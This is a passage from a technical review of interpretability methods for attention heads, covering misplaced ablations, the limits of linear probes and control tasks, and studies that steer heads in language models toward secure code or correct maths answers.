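A researcher can also remove something other than the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error while checking an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. Each layer has 12 heads that output 64 numbers each, so its attention output has $12 \times 64 = 768$ numbers. The program zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the output projection, when every number already contained contributions from all 12 heads.

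Let $P_h$ be the matrix that keeps the 64 numbers in block $h$ and sets the rest to zero. Leaving aside a constant that the projection adds, the two procedures remove

$$\text{before the projection: } W_O^h\, o^h \qquad\qquad \text{after the projection: } P_h \sum_k W_O^k\, o^k$$

The second removes one twelfth of the numbers in every head's contribution and leaves the other eleven twelfths of head $h$'s contribution in place.

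Huang compared the procedures on a copying task. Each prompt lists four random words, then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Huang removed each head in both ways and measured how much the log-probability of the right word fell. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five again did not overlap.

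Because the misplaced ablation removes part of every head's output, it can make a head look more or less important than it is. Huang's code checks that an ablation zeroes the chosen head's output before the projection and leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) also zeroes heads before the projection, and checks that every ranking leads to the same performance once all heads are removed. This performance check would not catch the error Huang found, because zeroing all the blocks after the projection also removes everything the heads contribute.

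### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy can hide damage even when the ablation is done correctly. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its score. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, so accuracy could fall a long way, but only if an ablation changed which word the model ranked first.

The average log-probability of the right word in the copying task was $-0.83$, or a probability of about 44%. If removing a head lowers this to 30% and every other word stays below 30%, the model's answer doesn't change, so accuracy doesn't reflect the damage. Huang therefore ranked heads by the change in log-probability, which can show damage even when accuracy is near 0% or 100%.

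Log-probability is harder to interpret when the model can't do the task, as with addition here. The correct sum had an average log-probability of $-7.44$, or a probability of about 0.06%. A head could change this value by making the model more or less likely to write any number. That would show that the head affects the output, but not that it helps with addition.

### Control heads and new examples

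Some heads will rank highest even if all the differences are due to chance, so scoring the top heads on the examples used to choose them tends to exaggerate their importance. Huang split the 200 copying examples in half, chose the top five heads on one half and scored them on the other. The order of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

On the new examples, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. Huang compared this with two kinds of control:

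- 1,000 random groups of five heads had an average effect of 0.029.
- 1,000 groups with the same number of heads from each layer, but none of the chosen five, had an average effect of 0.051.

None of the 2,000 control groups had as large an effect as the chosen heads. The second control matters because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect nearly everything that follows. All these figures average the effects of removing heads one at a time, so they don't measure the effect of removing a whole group at once.

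Huang then tested whether the heads mattered specifically for copying. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum in the addition task by about 0.273. The difference between the effects on copying and addition was 0.139, and about 8% of random groups had a difference at least that large ($p = 0.078$). In the single larger run Huang had committed to, with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and $p$ rose to 0.274, although the heads' effect on copying still exceeded both controls.

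In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 and none of the random groups matched it. But that model also got every addition problem wrong, so addition was a poor comparison task for both models. A task they can do would better test whether the heads are specific to copying. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the 0.412 may come from spoofing.

### Which choices exaggerate a head's importance?

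An ablation method that exaggerates a head's importance can make the head seem essential even though a probe detects nothing in its output, while a method that hides importance can make a head with a high probe score look unused.

| Choice | Likely error in the head's apparent importance |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Too high if the model relies on the head's constant part |
| Resample ablation | Too high if the new output gives false information |
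| Mean ablation | Too low if the average still contains the signal of interest; too high if the average is an unnatural value |
| Optimal ablation | Too low if the fitted constant brings in other mechanisms |
| Zeroing after the output projection | Too high or too low |
| Accuracy at a floor or near a ceiling | Too low |
| Choosing and scoring heads on the same examples | Too high |
| No control heads | Too high if removing almost any head would do similar damage |

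Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. For example, spoofing from zero ablation can badly distort the model's probabilities without changing its answers, so a researcher who measures accuracy when it is near its ceiling may still conclude that the head does nothing.

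## What can a linear probe find that is not special to the head, and what can it miss?

A linear probe can score highly on a head that does nothing special. *For What Reason?* (2026), which studies how language models handle words like "so" and "yet", trained a probe on every attention head and took high accuracy as a sign that a head is likely to be central to the model's decision. Probes on some heads in layer 3 predicted sentiment almost perfectly. But a head that early could reach such a score just by copying a word like "wonderful", and many other heads could do the same. A probe can also give a low score to a head that the model depends on.

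### Labels that are already in the input

Suppose the vectors of positive and negative adjectives differ on average by $\Delta x$. A head that puts nearly all its attention on an adjective with vector $x_j$ outputs roughly $W_V x_j$, so its average outputs for the two classes differ by about $W_V\,\Delta x$. This difference is zero only if $W_V$ maps $\Delta x$ to zero. Any head that attends to the adjective is therefore likely to carry its sentiment, whatever else the head does.

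In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to tell prompts with positive adjectives from prompts with negative ones. When tested on adjectives that did not appear in training, the probe on the input embeddings was 100% accurate, before any head or MLP had run. It could classify new adjectives because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

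Leung then chose a label that no single word determines. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" count as negative. This label is an exclusive or (XOR), because a phrase is negative if it has either a negative adjective or a "not", but not both. Probe accuracy on this label was 50% at the embeddings, 73% at layer 4 and 100% by layer 8. So the model's layers made the label linearly readable, although the experiment doesn't show which heads were responsible.

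Fitting the same probe to the embeddings is a quick first check of whether the information is special to the head. For a single head, a closer comparison averages the embeddings using the head's attention weights. If that average predicts the label as well as the head's output does, the head has attended to the right word but added nothing to what that word's embedding already contained.

The information a probe finds can also come from an earlier layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* warns that a probe may do well at one layer because the residual stream still carries information that a much earlier layer added. A head that reads the residual stream can pass this information on to its output.

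When a probe does beat the embeddings, the improvement can be modest. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to identify which of ten emotions a description expresses. The table shows their accuracy on new descriptions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier that uses only word frequencies | 54.6% |
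| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

Compared with guessing, the layer-11 probe gains 54 percentage points, but the embeddings alone account for 45 of them.

A random network can also support a good probe. Even random embeddings give each word its own fixed vector, so a probe can learn which words go with which label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies of it with random weights. If $k$ of the random copies do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

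$$p = \frac{1+k}{101}$$

Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, but the probes' success there is not evidence that training produced it. Similarly, some heads in the counting transformer separated the classes perfectly with random weights.

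### Cues that happen to match the label

A probe can also learn something that tends to occur with the label. If most of the sentences with plural subjects in a dataset are about animals, a probe for plural subjects may partly detect animals. Held-out accuracy won't reveal this if the test sentences have the same bias.

One remedy is to test the probe on data from a different source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict how well language learners write. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human ratings, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on texts from the collections they were trained on, but by only 0.043 on texts from other collections. The study concludes that the probes relied partly on cues such as a text's language and topic.

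Another check is to write test examples in which the obvious cue points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, using requests worded like one kind of task that required another. On 220 of these requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three parts of the label right 60% of the time, while three classifiers that used only the text were right 36% to 39% of the time. The cues those classifiers rely on therefore can't fully explain the probes' score.

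### Memorised words

A probe with enough free weights can succeed by learning a separate answer for each word. Testing it on new sentences doesn't rule this out, because the same words appear again. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. Their main example is a probe that predicts a word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can only learn them word by word. They then define

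$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard.

| Vectors | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
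| Untrained network on ELMo's word embeddings | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The MLP probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the vectors represent grammar. Random tags are also harder to memorise from the second layer than from the first. The probe on the second layer therefore probably relies more on grammatical information that the model has computed, even though its accuracy on the real task is slightly lower than on the first layer and barely higher than on the untrained network.

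The equivalent control for a head and a label such as "the subject is plural" would give each subject noun a random label. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, the head may only be copying the noun's identity. A simpler safeguard is to use different nouns for training and testing, although similar embeddings can still help the probe, as they did in Leung's first experiment.

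The control has to test for the specific shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Patching worked more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, so they detected something besides position.

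Shuffling labels across individual examples is a weaker check than a control task. A probe can't predict shuffled labels on new examples however well it memorises the old ones, so it will score near chance even if it could easily memorise words. Shuffling can still catch errors such as test examples leaking into the training set.

Selectivity counts success on the control task as a fault of the probe, but that success also depends on how easily the probe can identify each word from the vectors. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method looked the most selective on other tests but scored 74% on a control task, which made it look the least selective. A low selectivity score shows only that memorisation could explain a result.

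### Picking the best of many heads

Chance can inflate the highest probe score among many heads, just as it can inflate the largest ablation effect. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, none of which carries the label, and the test set has 100 examples. Each head's accuracy will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores are independent, the best head will typically reach about 66% by chance.

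*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) measured this effect for a related score in Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 heads. The score is the correlation between the distances separating demographic groups in a head's outputs and the differences between those groups' answers in real surveys. When Robbani randomly reassigned the groups, the best head still reached correlations as high as about 0.34 to 0.46. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head's correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 when Robbani chose the head using one set of data and scored it on another.

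The match could also come from the names of the groups, because groups with similar names may also have similar opinions. The similarity of the names alone correlated with the survey differences at 0.21 to 0.64. After Robbani corrected for it, one head still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six types of group, so the names explained only part of the match.

### Information that the task doesn't need

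A probe can pass all these checks and still find information the model doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They compared models trained on this data with others trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

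For the simplest model, a probe identified tense with 82.2% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.4% after ordinary training. Across four models and three grammatical properties, the two accuracies were always within three points of each other. Much of the information came from the word embeddings the models started with. When the simplest model started with random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell from 84% to 60%. Probes still identified the properties at above-chance rates, whether or not the task required them.

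They also trained a network on an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings. In half the strings, they inserted the letter "c" at random places where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, even though they did the task equally well. None of these networks was a transformer, so the effect sizes may not carry over to attention heads.

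Large transformers seem to represent combinations of features that they have no obvious reason to compute. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about where cities are. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A linear probe on the residual stream could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. The same was true of every other pair of features Marks tried.

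Chance alone doesn't seem to explain this. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, a probe could still detect "Alice" and "not", but it did no better on their XOR than the 75% it could get by checking whether at least one was present. So comparing probes on trained and untrained networks won't necessarily expose information that the model doesn't need, because training can produce such information as a by-product.

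One possible explanation is that the model represents when two features occur together. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR and $ab$ is 1 only when both features are present. A linear probe that can read $a$, $b$ and $ab$ can therefore read their XOR too. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that a network can represent $ab$ for every pair of $m$ features with far fewer neurons than pairs, roughly $m^{2/3}$, if only a few features are present at a time. *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests that sufficiently random directions would even allow a linear readout of any such logical combination, with some error. But the shuffled LLaMA model shows that random weights are not always enough.

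These combinations can make a probe fail on new data. Suppose a researcher wants to detect $a$, but $b$ is absent from all the training examples. Then $a$ and $a\oplus b$ are identical in training, so a probe may rely equally on both. When $b$ is present, $a\oplus b$ is the opposite of $a$, and the two signals cancel out. However, Marks trained a probe for true statements only on Alice's statements, and it worked well on Bob's, perhaps because the model represents $a$ more strongly than the combination. Probes generalised less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

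### What one head can't separate

XOR also shows how a linear probe can miss information. Suppose a model reads two bits followed by an equals sign, and a probe on a first-layer head at the equals sign has to tell whether the bits differ. As in the counting transformer, the probe's score has the same sign as a sum with a separate term for each token:

$$F(x_1,x_2) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + c$$

It follows that

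$$F(0,1) + F(1,0) = F(0,0) + F(1,1)$$

To detect XOR, the probe needs both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible. This is true regardless of the head's size or training. The limit may not apply to a head in a later layer if earlier layers have already combined the bits.

But two first-layer heads are enough. Suppose one head gives each 1 twice as much attention as any other token and outputs its total attention on 1s. The other does the same for 0s. The equals sign also gets some attention.

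| Bits | Attention on 1s (head A) | Attention on 0s (head B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

A probe on both heads can classify all four inputs correctly with a cut-off of 0.9, but a linear probe on either head alone can classify at most three correctly. Probing heads one at a time would therefore underestimate the information the two heads carry together.

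The construction works because a second 1 adds less attention than the first, 0.3 instead of 0.5. A reader of Marks's post suggested that something similar might happen in large models. If a head carries two features, they compete for its attention, so the model represents each one slightly differently when the other is present. A probe that combines several heads could use these differences to detect the XOR.

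Head A also shows that a label can be present without being linearly readable. Its output is 0.5 when the bits differ and either 0 or 0.8 when they match. A classifier that checks whether the output is between 0.3 and 0.7 would always be right, and a later MLP could do the same. So the model can solve the task using this head alone, even though no linear probe on the head can recover the label.

Linear probes may rarely miss simple grammatical labels that a nonlinear probe could find. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear and MLP probes that predict a word's dictionary form or its inflection. In English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, the MLP probes were rarely more selective than the linear ones. In Turkish, the MLP probes were more selective for several families of models. Individual words provide much of this information, so the results are weaker evidence about labels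 that depend on combining several words.

### Looking in the wrong place

A head has an output at every token position, so a probe at the answer position can miss what the head does elsewhere. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows how much position can matter, although it probed the residual stream rather than the outputs of individual heads. It used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions while the model was still reasoning. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, compared with 88% for a probe that could use many positions.

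The better probe was an attention probe, which learns where to look as well as what to look for. In its simplest form, its score is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}\,(v\cdot x_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $q$ determines how much weight each position gets and $v$ reads the label. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a more powerful version with several such heads and an MLP in front. Some of the improvement from 32% to 88% could come from the attention probe combining clues that the model itself hadn't yet combined. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28%, but since no probe can predict random labels on new questions, that doesn't settle the matter.

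A head may also matter because it affects where later heads attend. For example, an early head could mark "keys" as the subject of "The keys to the cabinet", and a later head could use the mark to find the word and copy its grammatical number. The mark would be the same for singular and plural subjects, so a probe for number on the early head's output could perform at chance. But without the mark, the later head might copy from "cabinet" instead, and the model would choose the wrong verb form.

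To see how this works, let $o_j$ be the early head's output at position $j$. Leaving out layer normalisation and the usual scaling, it adds

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K W_O\, o_j)$$

to the score that decides how much a later head at position $i$ attends to position $j$. Here $W_O$ belongs to the early head, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to the later one. A probe would have to predict "this word is the subject" instead of "the subject is plural" to find what the early head contributes.

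Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers with two layers of one head each to close nested brackets such as "([{}])", which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions those probes used had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking the second-layer head from attending to the correct open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random position lowered it by 1.4.

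Other tests suggested that the nesting information does help set the second head's attention. So the model may use the information a probe finds, but for a purpose the researcher didn't have in mind, and it may not need that information.

### A vision transformer that counts

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions within one model. They studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, the CLS token, gathers information for the final answer. They trained the model, which had 12 layers of 12 heads each, to count between one and ten black shapes, and it got every training and test image right.

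They tested what the model used by taking pairs of images with different counts and copying a token's vector from one run into the other at the same layer. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token, which tested what was decodable. The probes were trained and tested on 1,000 images, with a quarter of them for testing.

| Layers | Probe on an object token | Effect of patching an object token | Probe on the CLS token | Effect of patching the CLS token |
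|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low accuracy | Adding or removing an object changes the count | Low accuracy | None |
| Middle | Accuracy rising | Can change the count to the other image's | Above 90% | None |
| Final | Above 90% | None | High accuracy | Changes the count to the other image's |

The most surprising result came from the middle layers. Huang and Chang used two images, one showing only a square and the other showing the same square with a second object. They copied the square's token from the run on the two-object image into the run on the one-object image. This added no object, but the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. The square's token must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image, although probes recovered the count from such tokens poorly.

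Patching didn't always transfer the full count. In one test, the researchers patched a rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern.

They suggest that attention moves information about the count between the object tokens in the middle layers and then into the CLS token. This would explain why patching the CLS token too early has no effect, since later layers can still update it from the object tokens. In the final layers, the object tokens contain the count but no longer pass it on. After the last attention layer they can't, because the model has no other way to move information between tokens.

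The gap in the middle layers may be partly due to differences between the tests. The patching test needs only enough information to move the answer from one count to another, while the probe has to choose among ten counts. The probe also had only 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers, so it could fit almost any training labels and still do badly on new images. A probe trained on more images to tell one object from two would give a fairer comparison.

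The experiment patches whole token vectors, each of which contains contributions from many heads and MLPs, so the results can't show which heads matter. They do suggest how a head could have a high probe score but no effect. If a last-layer head writes the count into an object token, a probe can read it there, but no later layer can move it to the CLS token.

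## How often do the two rankings disagree in large language models?

Researchers often choose attention heads by probe accuracy to steer a large language model. If the heads with the highest probe accuracy also controlled the model's behaviour, changing their outputs should steer it well. Much of the evidence about large models comes from these steering experiments, although one study also probed and ablated the same heads.

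### Why researchers choose heads by probe accuracy

Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the practice in *Inference-Time Intervention*, where they used it to make language models answer questions more truthfully. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, describe the method as part of a comparison of ways to steer models. The researcher collects examples with and without the wanted behaviour, fits a linear probe to each head's output and keeps the heads with the highest accuracy on held-out examples. While the model writes, the researcher shifts the output of each chosen head:

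$$o^h \leftarrow o^h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\frac{\Delta\mu_h}{\lVert\Delta\mu_h\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta\mu_h$ is the difference between the head's average outputs on the two kinds of example, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction. The strength $\alpha$ is how many standard deviations the output moves.

A head can have a good probe score even if this shift has no effect. In a last-layer head, the shift changes the logit difference only if $\Delta\mu_h$ has a nonzero component along the readout direction.

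The main argument for choosing heads by probe accuracy is the success with truthfulness, which shows that intervening on heads that probe well can change what a model writes. But other heads might have worked as well or better, and the intact model may not rely on the chosen ones. LoFiT, a method from 2024, instead learns from the task which heads to change, and its developers reported better results than with inference-time intervention. The improvement may not come from the choice of heads, however, because LoFiT also learns the vectors it adds.

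### Probing and ablating the same heads

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared the two rankings directly to find which of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct affect whether it writes secure Python code. They studied five kinds of security flaw separately. For each programming task, they sampled several answers from the model and labeled each one safe or vulnerable using CodeQL, a program that checks code for known flaws. They then paired safe answers with vulnerable ones.

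Each head's probing score is the accuracy of a linear probe trained to tell safe answers from vulnerable ones, using the head's average output over all the tokens of an answer. The probe was trained on 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest.

For the ablation scores, they set one head's output to zero at every token of the answer. The model didn't write new code in this test. Instead, they fed it a safe and a vulnerable answer to the same task and calculated the average log-probability per token of each, $\ell_{\text{safe}}$ and $\ell_{\text{vuln}}$. The score for head $h$ is the change in the model's preference for the safe answer:

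$$\Delta_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\ell_{\text{safe}}^{-h} - \ell_{\text{vuln}}^{-h}\right) - \left(\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{vuln}}\right)\right]$$

The superscript $-h$ means that head $h$ is missing. The score is negative if the head normally favours safe code and positive if it favours vulnerable code.

Yan and Yao calculated $\Delta_h$ for the 256 heads with the highest probe accuracy for each of five kinds of flaw. The rank correlations between the probe ranking and $\Delta_h$ ranged from −0.072 to 0.023, and none was distinguishable from zero. Depending on the flaw, the most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy. Steering only the 48 heads with the highest probe accuracy, as Cai and colleagues did in one test, would have left out the most influential head for all five flaws.

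### How much does a correlation near zero show?

The correlation uses signed effects, so it can be near zero even if the best-probed heads matter most. Suppose eight heads, listed from the best probe to the worst, have effects of +4, −4, −3, +3, +2, −2, −1 and +1. The effects get smaller in magnitude as the probes get worse, but the rank correlation between probe rank and signed effect is −0.05. Correlating probe accuracy with the magnitude of the effect, $|\Delta_h|$, would avoid this problem, but Yan and Yao don't report that figure.

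Leaving out the other 768 heads also pulls the correlation towards zero, because the remaining heads have similar probe scores. If both scores were normally distributed across all the heads, with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation within the best-probed quarter would be about 0.27. A correlation of 0.2 would shrink to 0.10, which is too small to detect reliably with 256 heads, so Yan and Yao could easily have missed a weak relationship across the whole model. But some of the omitted heads might have larger effects than any they ablated, which would make the disagreement worse.

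The positions of the five most influential heads don't depend on the correlation, but five is a small sample. If probe rank were unrelated to influence, there would be a 24% chance of all five ranking 64th or lower. The result is therefore consistent with the rankings being unrelated within this group, and it doesn't suggest that heads that probe well tend to be unimportant.

The probe ranking itself is also noisy. Three of the five kinds of flaw had about 400 pairs for probing, which leaves about 160 answers for measuring accuracy. A head that is right 60% of the time would vary by about 4 percentage points by chance, enough to reorder many heads with similar scores. If two scores have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, meaning the shares of their variance that aren't noise, the observed correlation is roughly

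$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Suppose the heads' true probe accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. Then $R_1 = 9/(9+16) = 0.36$, and even if the true accuracies correlated perfectly with a noiseless ablation score, the measured accuracies would correlate with it at only 0.6.

Probe accuracy also differed greatly between kinds of flaw. For path traversal, in which a program lets users reach files they shouldn't, none of the 256 heads reached 65% accuracy, so the probe ranking orders heads that all do poorly. A probe on the residual stream reached at least 71% for every kind of flaw, so the information about path traversal may be spread over many heads, or MLPs may supply part of it.

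For improper certificate validation, in which a program fails to check that it has connected to the right server, 960 heads reached 65%. One likely reason is that the flaw is often visible in a few words of code, such as `verify=False`. The probe uses head outputs from the whole answer, so a head could score highly just by copying those words.

The ablation scores are imperfect too, because zeroing one head at a time can overrate heads that supply a constant output and miss heads that other heads can replace.

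### Steering the heads that each method chose

Yan and Yao then tested both rankings by steering. For each head, they computed the average difference between safe and vulnerable answers and scaled it by the spread of the head's outputs. They added these scaled differences to the heads that ranked highest in one of the two rankings. The model wrote code for new tasks, 70 for path traversal and 51 for each of the other flaws. They used CodeQL to check the code for the flaw and GPT-4.1 to judge whether it did what the task required.

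The table shows the percentage of answers with the flaw. It also shows a joint score (higher is better), which is the percentage of correct answers multiplied by the share of answers without the flaw.

| Flaw | Vulnerable, no steering | Vulnerable, probe-chosen heads | Vulnerable, ablation-chosen heads | Joint score, no steering | Joint score, probe-chosen heads | Joint score, ablation-chosen heads |
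|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 48.9 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 40.7 | 42.4 | 64.6 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 38.8 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 54.0 | 44.1 |

Steering the ablation-chosen heads left fewer vulnerable answers than steering the probe-chosen heads for all five flaws. It reduced the vulnerability rate by an average of 20.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the probe-chosen heads. The difference was largest for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's code. Of 51 answers, 9 were vulnerable with the ablation-chosen heads and 27 with the probe-chosen heads.

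But steering the ablation-chosen heads often made the code less likely to work. On the joint score, the probe-chosen heads did better for three of the five flaws. For unsafe deserialisation, where loading a data file can run hidden code, the two methods left 12 and 10 vulnerable answers out of 51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steering the probe-chosen heads raised the share of correct answers from 58.8% to 70.6%, while steering the ablation-chosen heads lowered it to 54.9%.

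Both methods used the same kind of steering vector, so this is a fairly good test of the choice of heads. It is imperfect because Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the steering strength separately for each method. They picked the settings with the best joint score on the same tasks in the table, which makes both methods look better than they would on new tasks. For cross-site scripting, the probe-chosen heads got their best joint score at the weakest steering strength tried. Stronger steering at those heads might have removed more flaws, but it didn't improve the joint score.

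The ablation-chosen heads also all come from the 256 heads with the highest probe rank. The comparison therefore shows that ablation can improve on probe rank within a group already selected by probing, but not how well ablation would do by itself. Yan and Yao report that steering randomly chosen heads didn't reduce vulnerabilities, but they give no figures.

For four of the flaws, the researchers also steered the probe-chosen heads along the probe's own weight vector, keeping the number of heads and the strength the same. For three of the four, this gave a lower joint score than steering along the average difference. A poor steering result can therefore come from the choice of vector as well as the choice of heads.

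### Steering towards correct answers

Dutta and colleagues tested more models, but their experiments separate the choice of heads from other choices less cleanly. They asked models to answer mathematics problems directly, labelled each problem by whether the model got it right, and recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt. They then compared two steering methods. Inference-time intervention steers the eight heads with the best probes, while COMPASS steers eight heads chosen by how much their separation should change the logits.

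The table shows the percentage of correct answers. GSM8K and SVAMP contain word problems at about primary school level, and MATH-500 contains harder ones.

| Model | Test | No steering | Probe-chosen heads | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
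| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

Steering the probe-chosen heads lowered accuracy in eight of the nine cases and raised it by 7 points in the ninth, Llama on GSM8K. For Llama on MATH-500, the paper's text gives the starting accuracy as 40.8% instead of 42.4%.

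It is less clear how much of this damage comes from choosing the wrong heads, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Inference-time intervention could pick heads from any layer, whereas COMPASS used only a few layers near the end of the model. The methods may also steer in different directions. The main text describes inference-time intervention as steering along the probe's direction, but the appendix describes it as using the same average difference as COMPASS.

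The strength of the push may also be a cause. Dutta and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 8 to 32 for inference-time intervention and reported the best result. Even $\alpha = 8$ moves a head's output by eight standard deviations, far outside its normal range. In an early layer, such a push could disrupt much of the computation in later layers. A weaker push might have done no harm, or even helped.

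In another experiment, with Llama on MATH-500, Dutta and colleagues varied the heads and the direction separately while keeping the layers and $\alpha$ fixed.

| Heads | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 40.8% |
| Chosen by COMPASS | Average difference | 45.0% |
| Random, from the same layers | Average difference | 41.1% |
| Chosen by COMPASS | Random | 39.7% |

Changing either the heads or the direction removed the gain, so both mattered. But this experiment compares the COMPASS heads with random heads, not with the best-probed heads in the same layers. Steering random heads in those layers did almost no harm, so the much larger drop from steering probe-chosen heads may be due more to where those heads were in the model than to their probe scores.

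The label may also explain why good probes were a poor guide. A head whose output reflects how hard a problem is could help a probe predict whether the model will answer correctly, but changing that output to make the problem look easier wouldn't help the model solve it. The heads COMPASS selected seem to work differently. Correct answers usually began with the word "To", as in "To find the total", and COMPASS looked for heads that made such openings more likely. The steered models then wrote out a short calculation before answering.

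On GSM8K, steering only the top-ranked head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and steering all eight raised it to 83.7%. When so few heads account for most of the gain, a ranking can be reasonable for most heads and still miss the ones a researcher needs.

### When hundreds of heads have perfect probes

Probe accuracy can also fail to rank the heads at all. Cai and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-8B follow simple instructions, such as ending every answer with "Hope this helps!", without putting them in the prompt. To find the relevant heads, they gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included the instruction. They used probes to distinguish the two prompts from the head outputs just before the model began to answer.

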